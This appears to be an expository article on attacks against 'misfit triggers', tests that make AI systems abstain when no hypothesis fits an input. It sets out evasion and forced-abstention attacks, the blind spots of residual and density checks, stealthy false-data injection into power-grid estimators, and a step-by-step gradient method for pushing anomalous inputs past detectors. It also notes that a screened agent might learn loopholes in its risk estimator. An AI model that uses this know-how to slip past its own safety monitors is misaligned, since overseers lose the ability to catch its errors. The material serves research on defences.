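# Adversarial manipulation of model-misfit triggers for AI abstention

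## What is a misfit trigger, and what would an attacker want from it?

A misfit trigger is a rule that makes an AI system abstain from acting on an observation that none of its hypotheses can explain. A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data arise, and it assigns a probability to every possible observation. For example, a diagnostic system might have several hypotheses about which illnesses produce which blood values, and a plant monitor might have several about how a boiler behaves. If a reading is very improbable under every hypothesis, the likeliest explanation is that none of them covers what is happening, so there is little reason to trust advice based on them. The system then abstains and a fallback takes over, either a person who reviews the case or a safe default setting for the machinery.

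The underlying test comes from statistics, where people use it to check whether a model is any good. Running it automatically on every input creates a new problem when someone may want it to fail. In an evasion attack, a person who wants the system to act on an input it should refuse alters that input until some hypothesis appears to explain it. In a forced-abstention attack, a person who wants to stop the system from working alters ordinary inputs until no hypothesis explains them.

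### Hypotheses, posteriors and checks of fit

A Bayesian system begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over its hypotheses before any data arrive. Each hypothesis h also gives the data x a probability, P(x | h), which statisticians call the likelihood of h. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, yields the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses once the data are in:

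P(h | x) = P(h) · P(x | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(x | h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses. In machine learning, a hypothesis is often one setting of a neural network's weights. There are too many settings to list, so the system uses a sample from the posterior instead.

The system predicts the next observation by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability. A posterior predictive check compares this average, called the posterior predictive distribution, with the data already in hand. One draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates a data set from it, and repeats this many times, then checks whether the real data resemble the simulated data, either as a whole or in a summary such as the largest value. If they do not, the model has failed to describe some aspect of the data, according to *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari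 and colleagues, 2020).

The same authors know of no general way to choose which checks to run or to decide when a failed check calls for a change to the model. They advise looking for checks that would probably fail if the model were about to give misleading answers to the questions that matter most. In their workflow, a statistician looks at the failure and uses judgement, whereas a misfit trigger replaces that judgement with a number.

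### The rule

Suppose the system has drawn K hypotheses, h₁ to h_K, from its posterior. For an observation x, let t_k(x) be the tail probability under h_k: the chance, if h_k were true, of an observation at least as improbable as x. The trigger fires when

max t_k(x) < α,

where the maximum runs over the K hypotheses and α is a small threshold, such as 0.001. In words, the system abstains when even the best-fitting hypothesis in its sample makes the observation too improbable. The misfit score can then be the negative base-10 logarithm of the largest tail probability, so that a higher score means a worse fit and a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a score of 3.

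The rule uses tail probabilities because raw probabilities are misleading. Every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so getting such an improbable sequence is not odd. Its tail probability is 1 because every other sequence is equally improbable.

Taking the maximum means that one adequate explanation is enough for acceptance, which limits false alarms. As long as the true hypothesis is always among the K, the trigger fires on at most a fraction α of ordinary inputs, because the true hypothesis alone gives a tail probability below α no more often than that. An attacker who wants to evade the trigger needs a good fit with only one hypothesis, while an attacker who wants to force abstention needs a bad fit with all K. The trigger's behavior also depends heavily on how the operator sets α and on where the K hypotheses come from, which is a serious concern when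 a trained network proposes them.

### Three hypotheses and a reading of 20

Suppose three hypotheses about a sensor are equally likely. Each predicts normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 10 under hypothesis A, 12 under B and 14 under C. The actual reading is 20.

That is ten standard deviations from A's mean, eight from B's and six from C's. The likelihood under a normal distribution is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the three likelihoods are in the ratio e⁻⁵⁰ to e⁻³² to e⁻¹⁸. All three are tiny, but the posterior depends only on their ratios, and C's likelihood is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times B's. The posterior probability of C is therefore 0.9999992. A system that relied only on its posterior would treat C as settled and act on it.

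By contrast, the tail probability is very low. If C were true, only about two readings in a billion would fall six or more standard deviations from the mean, and the tail probabilities under A and B are even lower. The misfit score is 8.7, so the trigger fires. A posterior predictive check also shows the misfit. Practically every simulated reading comes from C, and only about one in a billion is 20 or more.

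| Reading | Largest posterior probability | Largest tail probability | Trigger at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.495 (B and C tie) | 0.32 | accepts |
| 14 | 0.88 (C) | 1 | accepts |
| 17 | 0.9997 (C) | 0.0027 | accepts |
| 20 | 0.9999992 (C) | 0.000000002 | abstains |

As a reading x rises above 14, where C fits best, the fit collapses but certainty about C keeps increasing. The logarithm of the odds of C over B is 2(x − 13), which grows without limit. This happens because the formula for the posterior divides by the probability of the reading under the whole set of hypotheses. That probability is the only number that records how improbable the reading was overall, and dividing by it removes that information from the result, so fit needs a separate test.

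The posterior in this example already includes the reading being checked, and Gelman and colleagues warn that using the same data to fit a model and judge its fit can make the check overly optimistic. This does no harm here, because every hypothesis has a fixed mean. If the set also included a hypothesis with an adjustable mean, fitting it to the reading would pull the mean to about 20 and the check would pass. Gelman and colleagues' remedy is cross-validation, which involves leaving out an observation, fitting the model to the rest, and seeing how well it predicts the one left out. The equivalent for a trigger in use is to weigh the hypotheses using only earlier data.

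### The guardrail that a misfit trigger would supplement

The safety motive for such a test is clearest in a proposal that lacks one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that screens an AI agent's actions. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action, treating harm as a yes-or-no event, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. This is difficult because nobody knows which theory (the paper's word for a hypothesis) is true, and different theories give different probabilities of harm.

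The paper compares the situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. The most pessimistic member's estimate is safe to use, because the correct member's estimate cannot be higher. But a guardrail that gave every far-fetched theory a veto would block everything, so the posterior has to determine which theories are considered.

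In the version that allows the data to change over time, the method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction β of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then takes the highest harm probability that any remaining theory gives. If β is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure never falls below the harm probability under the true theory. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and the designer wants 95 per cent assurance, β has to be below 0.0005.

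If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, because nobody thought of it or because the system cannot express it, then no positive β satisfies the condition and the guarantee does not apply. The paper acknowledges that its bounds "depend on the unknown true theory having nonzero prior weight".

An example in its appendix shows what can happen otherwise. Someone tosses a fair coin, but the prior splits all its weight equally between a theory that heads has a probability p above one half and a theory that heads has a probability of 1 − p. If p is 0.9, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, which fluctuates forever. A surplus of three heads gives odds of 729 to 1 for the first theory, and a surplus of three tails gives the same odds for the second. The posterior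 keeps swinging between near-certainty in each of these false theories and never converges. A test of fit would expose the problem quickly. Over 10,000 tosses, the first theory predicts about 9,000 heads with a standard deviation of 30, but the fair coin will have produced about 5,000.

The coin is a special case because the two wrong theories are equally far from the truth. More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth by relative entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts data from another. But the closest theory can predict everyday observations better than its rivals and still be badly wrong about the rare events in which harm occurs.

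The paper's experiment keeps this assumption. It uses a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, whose payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. The machine "explodes" if a payoff exceeds a certain level. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings, so the truth is always among the hypotheses. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with a β near zero rejected almost every action and earned little, while those with a β near one let the machine explode often. These results indicate how much reward is lost to caution, but not how the guardrail behaves when every hypothesis is wrong.

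With a misfit trigger, the system would treat its harm estimates as unsupported and abstain when no theory fits what it observes. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this supplement, and adding it would not restore their theorem, because the true theory may be missing from the set even when the trigger does not fire. Their paper gives the example of two theories, one on which "harm" means harm that has occurred and one on which it means harm that somebody has recorded. As long as the recording works, the two predict the same observations, so no test of fit can tell them apart. Such tests miss other anomalies for different reasons, some of them statistical.

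Related proposals contain rules that are easy to confuse with a misfit trigger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a Bayesian guardrail called Scientist AI, which can reject a query if its premise has a probability below a small threshold, because a probability conditional on a premise with effectively zero probability is undefined. This rule checks a supposition inside a question using one overall probability, whereas a misfit trigger examines an observation under each hypothesis separately.

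The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) withholds a prediction whenever issuing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by a set amount or more. This rule measures danger, which does not always accompany misfit. The reading of 20 would pass it if hypothesis C happened to predict no harm, and a reading that some hypothesis explains perfectly would fail it if the explanation were alarming.

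### Poor fit, disagreement and low confidence

Much of the research relevant to misfit triggers measures something else, and three signals in particular tend to be confused with one another. The first is poor fit under every hypothesis, as with the reading of 20. The second is disagreement among the hypotheses. A reading of 13, for example, lies one standard deviation from both B and C, so both explain it well, but they remain equally probable and make different predictions about the next reading. The third is low confidence in a class label, where a classifier spreads its probability over several answers.

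The standard way to measure disagreement is to train several networks independently, give them the same input and compute the variance of their outputs, as Rabanser (2025) describes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on systems that can abstain. For confidence in a label, the common baseline is the softmax response, which is the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from a network's raw class scores.

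Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two everyday cases. A handwritten mark may be so ambiguous between the digit 5 and the letter S that no amount of learning would settle it. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the data. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms is unsure whether a given mushroom is poisonous, but their uncertainty is epistemic because they could learn. Researchers conventionally measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities (how evenly they spread over the classes) and epistemic uncertainty by the variance across models.

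Neither measures fit. The ambiguous mark is typical of handwriting, so every hypothesis may fit it well and still give even odds. Conversely, networks that have all learned the same wrong rule will give the same answer for an input unlike anything in their training data. The softmax also has the same defect as the posterior. It exponentiates the class scores and divides by their total, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its output. Given the scores −50, −32 and −18, which are the log-likelihoods of the sensor example up to a constant, it returns the same 0.9999992 for C.

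### Selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection

Most of the experiments come from two research fields. One is selective prediction, in which a system can abstain from making a prediction. The system scores each input and issues the classifier's prediction if the score is within a threshold. Otherwise, it returns a symbol for "no answer". Rabanser gives the two standard measures: coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is its average error on those inputs. A system that accepts 900 of 1,000 inputs and gets 45 of the 900 wrong has a coverage of 90 per cent and a selective risk of 5 per cent.

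A result that goes back to Chow in 1957 gives the best rule when each abstention carries a fixed penalty. The rule predicts the most probable label if its probability clears a threshold that depends on the penalty, and abstains otherwise. The result assumes that the label probabilities are correct. Applied to the sensor, with the three hypotheses as labels, the rule accepts the reading of 20 because a label probability of 0.9999992 clears any sensible threshold.

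Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is about where an input comes from. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (2022) defines the task as deciding at test time whether a sample comes from the distribution that produced the training data. The paper distinguishes this from predictive uncertainty, which is meant to flag ordinary samples that the network gets wrong, and from the detection of adversarial examples, which are samples altered to fool the network. OOD detection also differs from detecting misfit. Images from a new hospital's scanner are OOD by origin, yet the existing hypotheses may explain them well, while a small share of ordinary inputs will always be rare enough to fit badly.

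*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that OOD detectors only loosely track what they are supposed to detect. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty wrongly treat uncertain inputs as foreign, it argues, and those based on a network's internal features wrongly treat distance in feature space as foreignness. In the paper's analysis, larger models, more data, a better representation of epistemic uncertainty and training on sample outliers did not fix the mismatch. Models that estimate the probability of the input itself, which come nearest to a test of fit, also had limitations. An attack that defeats an OOD detector may therefore be strong or weak evidence about misfit triggers, depending on which score the attacker manipulated.

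### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The headings here follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by these three attributes and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur.

Two of the goals in that scheme matter for a misfit trigger: integrity violation and availability breakdown. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev, one of its authors, describes the first as causing incorrect output and the second as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. Evasion attacks integrity and raises the selective risk, while forced abstention attacks availability and lowers the coverage. In the system above, which accepts 900 of 1,000 inputs, an attacker who gets 50 anomalous inputs accepted, each with a wrong answer, doubles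 the selective risk from 5 to 10 per cent. An attacker who gets 450 of the ordinary inputs it would have accepted rejected instead halves the coverage and sends 450 extra cases to the human reviewers.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, put both goals into a single formula. Let U(x) be the uncertainty that a system assigns to an input x, and let δ be the change that the attacker makes. The attacker solves

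minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

The attacker can set γ = 1 to lower the model's uncertainty, which the paper calls an overconfidence attack, or γ = −1 to raise it, an underconfidence attack. Unlike earlier attacks, both target the warning signal that people or other software rely on, regardless of whether the prediction is right. In the paper's examples, raising the uncertainty of a system that outlines tumours would burden doctors with needless reviews. Lowering it in a system that counts crowds from video could lead police officers to trust an undercount caused by bad light, putting lives at risk.

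Replacing U with the misfit score turns the overconfidence attack into evasion and the underconfidence attack into forced abstention. However, predictive uncertainty and fit are different signals, so an attack that succeeds against one may not succeed against the other. Ledda and colleagues also implemented and tested only the overconfidence attack, leaving the underconfidence attack to future work.

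The constraint in the formula is the perturbation budget. The bars around δ denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. For images, the norm is often the largest change to any single colour value, and a typical ε is 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget represents the limits of the attacker's power, and often the need to keep the change inconspicuous. It fits less well when an attacker builds an anomalous input from scratch, because there is no original to stay close to.

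In the sensor example, the attacker's budget determines which readings are at risk. With α at 0.001, the trigger accepts any reading within about 3.29 standard deviations of some hypothesis, which here means between 6.71 and 17.29. An attacker with a budget of 3 can lower the anomalous reading of 20 to 17, which the trigger accepts, or raise an ordinary reading of 15 to 18, which it refuses. A reading of 14 is safe because the attacker can raise it only to 17. Ledda and colleagues (2024) call the full range of values that an attacker can reach from a given input within the budget the uncertainty span, and they point out that the uncertainty attacks in the literature amount to combinations of pushing up and pushing down. Similarly, an input is at risk under a misfit trigger when its range of reachable scores includes the threshold.

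An attacker can do more than change the input. With access to the training data, an attacker could plant readings around 20 there, so that a hypothesis with a mean of 20 gains weight and the anomaly looks familiar. An attacker could also add a few extreme readings to the calibration data, the held-out ordinary inputs an operator uses to set the threshold, and so make the threshold more lenient for everyone. The attacker may also be the model's owner. Rabanser shows that an owner can create artificial uncertainty for chosen regions of input or groups of users, and so deny them service, while the model stays accurate overall. Finally, the attacker may be the agent whose actions the system screens. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that such an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

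Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the network's weights, the score and the threshold, and can compute which small change to the input moves the score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, though even a bare accept or refuse reveals something about where the threshold lies. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the design and the kind of training data but not the weights. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and a defence that has faced only attackers unaware of it has not been tested much.

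Attackers may also need to know something about the inputs. Ledda and colleagues (2024) describe two such attacks in their survey of earlier work. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, so the attacker needs the correct labels. Zeng and colleagues' attack disguises out-of-distribution samples, so the attacker needs to know which samples those are. An attacker who pushes every input in the same direction doesn't need either piece of information.

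## Which anomalies can a test of fit not see?

A test of fit measures how far an observation lies from what the hypotheses predict. If an attacker changes an observation into one that another hypothesis predicts just as well, that distance stays the same, so the test can't detect the change. For linear models, simple algebra shows exactly which changes go undetected.

### Three sensors and one temperature

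Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. They read 10.2, 9.8 and 10.0. Every possible temperature is a hypothesis, and the one that fits best is the average, 10. The residuals (the differences between the readings and this estimate) are 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.08. If noise is the only reason the sensors disagree, this sum exceeds 5.99 in 5 per cent of cases, so a test that rejects sums above 5.99 accepts these readings.

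If an attacker adds 5 to every reading, the estimate moves to 15, but the residual sum stays at 0.08 because the differences between the readings don't change. This is an evasion attack. In a forced-abstention attack, the attacker might instead add 2 to the first reading and subtract 2 from the second. The estimate stays at 10, which is correct, but the residual sum rises to 9.68 and the test rejects the readings.

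The general model is y = Hθ + noise. Here y lists the m readings, θ lists the n unknown quantities, and the matrix H records how strongly each reading depends on each unknown. In the example, H is a column of three ones. When the sensors are equally noisy, the least-squares estimate is (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy. Any vector that an attacker adds to the readings splits in exactly one way into Hc + b, where b is orthogonal to the columns of H (that is, Hᵀb = 0). The effects are

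new estimate = old estimate + c

new residuals = old residuals + b.

So the estimate responds only to the Hc part of the change and the residuals respond only to b, because least squares puts everything in the readings that bears on θ into the estimate and leaves the rest in the residuals. A test that uses only the residuals therefore can't show whether the estimate is right.

The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the test will detect it. Moving two sensors by 1.54 in opposite directions is enough to force an abstention, but moving all three together by 5 or by 500 doesn't change the residual sum. An attacker can also use the b part to hide a fault. If a fault has produced readings of 12.2, 7.8 and 10.0, adding (−2, 2, 0) reduces the residual sum to 0.08.

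### What a prior adds

The residual test treats all temperatures as equally plausible. Suppose the system also has a prior, from long experience, that puts the temperature at about 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A prior predictive check is the same as a posterior predictive check, except that it draws its hypotheses from the prior, which the readings have not influenced. Gelman and colleagues place the prior check before fitting a model and the posterior check after.

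Under the prior, the average of the three readings varies around 10 for two reasons. The temperature itself varies, with variance τ² (τ being the prior's standard deviation), and the sensor noise contributes a further 1/3. A check on all three readings amounts to

score = residual sum + (average − 10)² / (τ² + 1/3).

With τ = 1 and an average of 15, the second term is 25 divided by 4/3, or 18.75, so the score is 18.83. Honest readings score above 7.81 in only 5 per cent of cases, so the check catches the attack. It works because it measures how far the estimate is from its expected value, which is the only thing the residuals leave out.

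| Readings | Estimate | Residual sum (limit 5.99) | Prior predictive score, τ = 1 (limit 7.81) | Prior predictive score, τ = 10 (limit 7.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Plus (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 0.08 | 18.83 | 0.33 |
| Plus (2, −2, 0) | 10 | 9.68 | 9.68 | 9.68 |

The last column uses a wide prior (τ = 10), under which a temperature of 15 is unremarkable and the score falls to 0.33. The largest common shift that passes the check grows from about 3.2 degrees to about 28. As τ increases further, the check comes to depend on the residual sum alone.

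A narrow prior can make the system abstain even when no one has tampered with the sensors. If the temperature really has risen to 15, three accurate sensors produce the same readings as the attack, and the system abstains. The check can show that 15 is surprising, but not whether someone has tampered with the sensors.

A posterior predictive check is much weaker here, even with the narrow prior. The attacked readings move the centre from 10 in the prior to 13.75 in the posterior. The observed average of 15 is then only 1.64 standard deviations from the centre of the simulated averages, compared with 4.33 under the prior. Chance produces a gap of at least 1.64 standard deviations about one time in ten. A misfit trigger that draws its hypotheses from this posterior also accepts the readings, because the hypothesis at the posterior's centre already gives them a tail probability of 0.19, far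 above a threshold of 0.001.

Statisticians call such checks conservative because they raise the alarm less often than their nominal rate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists two remedies besides held-out data: calibrating the check on simulated data, and removing the tested summary's information from the posterior. The paper notes that such remedies can be impractical when each fit takes a lot of computation, and proposes a different test. The test fits a second distribution over the hypotheses so that their blended prediction matches the data as well as possible, then compares this distribution with the ordinary posterior. The two should agree as data accumulate if one hypothesis is adequate, but the second tends to stay spread out if none is. In a seismic case study, a visual comparison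 of the two distributions could reveal that the model had the wrong sensor locations.

However, this would help little against the common shift. The test flags data that a blend of hypotheses explains better than any single hypothesis, but a single temperature of 15 explains the shifted readings very well.

### False data in power grids

Power engineers face the same problem with much larger matrices. A control centre cannot observe the whole state of a grid directly, so it estimates the state from meter readings and uses the estimate to plan for faults and dispatch generators. Its standard safeguard, bad data detection, raises an alarm if the residuals are too large.

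*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that an attacker can get around this test. The paper uses the linear "DC" approximation of power flow, in which the unknowns are the voltage angles at the grid's buses (nodes). Its main theorem is the result above, that if unaltered readings pass the test, they still pass after the attacker adds Hc, and the estimate moves by c.

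The attack requires a good deal of access. The attacker must know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. H changes with maintenance and outages, and the information needed to work it out is normally available only inside control centres. The attacker must also be able to alter meter readings, and many of the meters are in protected substations.

But the attacker may not need many meters. The researchers simulated five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. In each one, an attacker who could choose which meters to alter needed only four to corrupt the estimate undetected. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, and a search on an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second. Four meters are enough because each bus connects to only a few others, so some columns of H have only four non-zero entries. Putting a chosen error into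 a chosen variable was harder, but never took more than 27 meters in that grid if the attacker accepted errors in other variables too. An attacker limited to a random set of meters needed 30 to 70 per cent of them for a reasonable chance of success.

Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that practical constraints kept the attacks from posing an immediate threat. They noted that experienced operators might notice something odd and that the linear model is inaccurate for large grids. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites a later experiment in which such an attack biased a state-of-the-art estimator by more than 50 per cent of the nominal value without triggering an alarm.

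Dán and Sandberg write in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that engineers had long known that residuals cannot reveal certain errors. An accidental error rarely takes exactly the form Hc, but an attacker can choose one that does.

One defense is to secure some of the meters, for instance by encrypting their signals. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a "basic" set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has as many measurements as there are unknowns, and these measurements alone determine the state. Any non-zero c would then require changing at least one protected reading, which the attacker cannot do.

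The temperature example has one unknown, so one secure sensor is enough. If the attacker can change only the first two readings and adds 5 to each, the residual sum rises to 16.75, which exceeds the limit. Adding 2.9 to each instead gives a residual sum of 5.69, which passes, and moves the estimate by 1.9. Protecting a basic set therefore prevents unlimited shifts but still allows small ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter also analysed attacks of this kind, in which the attacker exploits the error that the test must allow for.

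Full protection can be expensive. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) finds that a grid with N buses needs N − 1 protected measurements, however many meters it has. Bi and Zhang say a large system can need up to several hundred, and propose protecting the most important variables first. Finding the cheapest set of meters for this is computationally hard, but their approximate method took seconds on a 300-bus grid, where an exact method might take days. Dán and Sandberg instead use a limited budget to place encrypted devices where they maximise the number of meters an attacker would have to compromise.

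The other reply is to assume a prior on the state of the grid. *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid* (2017) assumes that the state variables follow a Gaussian distribution and gives the operator a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the probability of the readings under attack with their probability under normal operation. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks. But to calculate the ratio, the operator needs the distribution of the attacker's false data, which the operator is unlikely to know in a real attack.

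### Curved models and forged readings

The blind spot remains in real grids, which obey nonlinear equations. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe it geometrically. Physically possible readings form a curved surface in the much larger space of all conceivable readings, and the residual measures the distance to that surface. Moving along the surface does not change this distance, so the limit applies to every detector that relies on it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

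Xiao and Weng also argue that an attacker who lacks the grid's exact equations can learn the surface from old readings. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and then reconstructs the data with a decoder. Even if an autoencoder reconstructs real data perfectly, a small change to the code can produce readings far off the surface, so they build the general form of the power-flow equations into the decoder.

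Learned forgeries can have a weakness in that they lack the random noise of real meter readings. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, observe that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average reading for a given situation, which leaves out the noise because it is unpredictable. The forged readings then fit the grid model too well, and a test that looks only for large residuals passes them.

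A two-sided test also raises the alarm when the residual sum is suspiciously small. In simulations of grids with 14 and 118 buses, it detected up to 99 per cent of three kinds of learned attack, while the usual one-sided test detected at most 5 per cent at a similar rate of false alarms. The study did not cover attackers who adapt to the new test, and an obvious adaptation is to add realistic noise to the forgeries. The original attack still passes the two-sided test because it adds Hc to genuine readings, which preserves their noise.

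### Blind spots of summaries

Residuals are one example of a summary, a quantity that a check calculates from the data and uses in place of the data. A check cannot detect a change that leaves its summary the same. The average of the three sensors is another summary. Unlike a check on the residuals, a prior predictive check on the average alone detects the common shift of 5 but not the change of (2, −2, 0). The score of 18.83 covers both kinds of change because it combines the residuals and the average.

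These blind spots are large in high dimensions. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If a check reduces them to ten linear combinations, at least 3,062 independent directions of change have no effect on the result. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives an extreme example of a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. It will make confident predictions on any other set of images in which the first pixel varies in the same way. When a network learns its own summary of the input, its designers don't choose what the summary leaves out.

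An anomaly that a test of fit misses is dangerous only if it changes the system's action. A diagnostic system does not need to detect a change in the background of an X-ray if the background has no effect on its diagnosis. The common shift is dangerous because it can move the estimate as far as the attacker likes without affecting the test.

Using several summaries makes an anomaly harder to hide, because an attacker must keep all of them within their limits. But each summary also gives an attacker who wants to force an abstention another limit to push the data across. More checks also mean more false alarms unless the operator relaxes the individual thresholds.

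### Probability density as a misfit score

A check could try to avoid summaries by modelling the complete data and flagging whatever is improbable under the model. For continuous data, such a model gives a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and the check would treat a low density as a sign of an anomaly. Researchers on this subject often call this density the likelihood.

A density threshold can fail even without an attacker. Choi and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The model gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than its own training images. Other researchers reported similar results at about the same time. An attacker could therefore get a house number past the threshold without altering the image, but attackers can also use a model's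 gradients to raise or lower the likelihood of a particular image.

Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be very unusual. Suppose we have 784 independent measurements, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all of them are zero, and is about 10¹⁷⁰ times higher there than at a typical observation. Yet almost every observation lies at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784) from that point, because there is so much more volume farther out. An observation of 784 zeros would be extremely unusual, but a test for low density gives it the best possible score, and so does the misfit trigger's tail probability, which equals 1 there.

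A typicality test fixes this by accepting an observation only if its log-density is close to the distribution's average, much as the two-sided residual test rejects readings that fit too well. The 784 zeros fail by about 20 standard deviations. But the test still reduces each observation to a single number, so it misses some anomalies. An observation with one measurement at 28 and the other 783 at zero has exactly the average log-density and passes, even though a value 28 standard deviations from the mean should practically never occur.

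Another approach uses an ensemble of models. Choi and colleagues trained five models independently and scored each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the log-likelihood across the models, which is called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). An image scores well only if the models consistently assign it a high likelihood. This score correctly rejected the house numbers, and did so better than a typicality test based on distance.

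The result puzzled the researchers because their score, like plain density, was highest at the centre of a simple Gaussian, so it should not have solved the problem of typicality. They found that the models disagreed more about the house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. The score's success therefore depended on differences between imperfect models, which may not appear for other kinds of anomaly.

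Even a perfect density model may miss anomalies, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020) in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 centimetres, and the density of the side length s is s/4, which is three times higher at 3 than at 1. Describing the same cubes by volume divides this density by 3s², the rate at which volume grows with s. The result is 1/(12s), which is three times *lower* for the largest cubes than for the smallest. The change of coordinates has reversed the ranking of the cubes by density, although the cubes and their frequencies are the same.

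Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any ranking of the observations, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density follow that ranking, and altering a single coordinate is enough. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Typicality tests fail in the same way, because some changes of coordinates make the density uniform, and then every point is equally typical.

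They illustrate the problem with an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and almost all the rest are near-black. Most people would call the white pixels anomalous. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times more volume in colour space than the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A density test would flag only a particular dark grey, which is hard to tell from black by eye.

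The argument assumes that, at least given unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how one describes it. One could object that designers rarely choose coordinates at random, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people seldom tamper with them in practice. The residual test benefits from measuring distance in units of sensor noise, which is a reasoned choice about which differences matter. Nobody makes a comparable choice about raw pixels, whose values depend on how engineers happened to design the camera and its software.

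Le Lan and Dinh prefer methods that make such assumptions explicit. One is the density ratio, which divides an input's density under a model of normal data by its density under a "background" model of anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the background model requires a guess about what anomalies look like, and Choi and colleagues consider having to specify this in advance a severe flaw when the anomalies come from an adversary. If an anomalous input has a density of 10⁻⁹ under the normal model and 10⁻¹² under the background model, the ratio favours "normal" by a thousand to one.

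## How are anomalous inputs pushed past trained detectors?

An attacker can work out a linear model's blind spots from its equations. Nobody can do this for a trained detector, which is a nonlinear function of thousands of numbers. But an attacker with a copy of the network can use backpropagation, the calculation used to train it, to find changes to an input that lower its misfit score.

### Following the gradient

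The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises as each number in the input increases. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights. An evasion attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input instead. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). If the attacker knows the score, the threshold and the budget ε, it works like this:

1. Start with an anomalous input that the system refuses.
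2. Compute the gradient of the misfit score at the current version of the input.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that lowers the score, which is down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit. This is the projection in the method's name.
5. Stop if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

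The attacker takes many short steps because the gradient of a curved function changes along the way.

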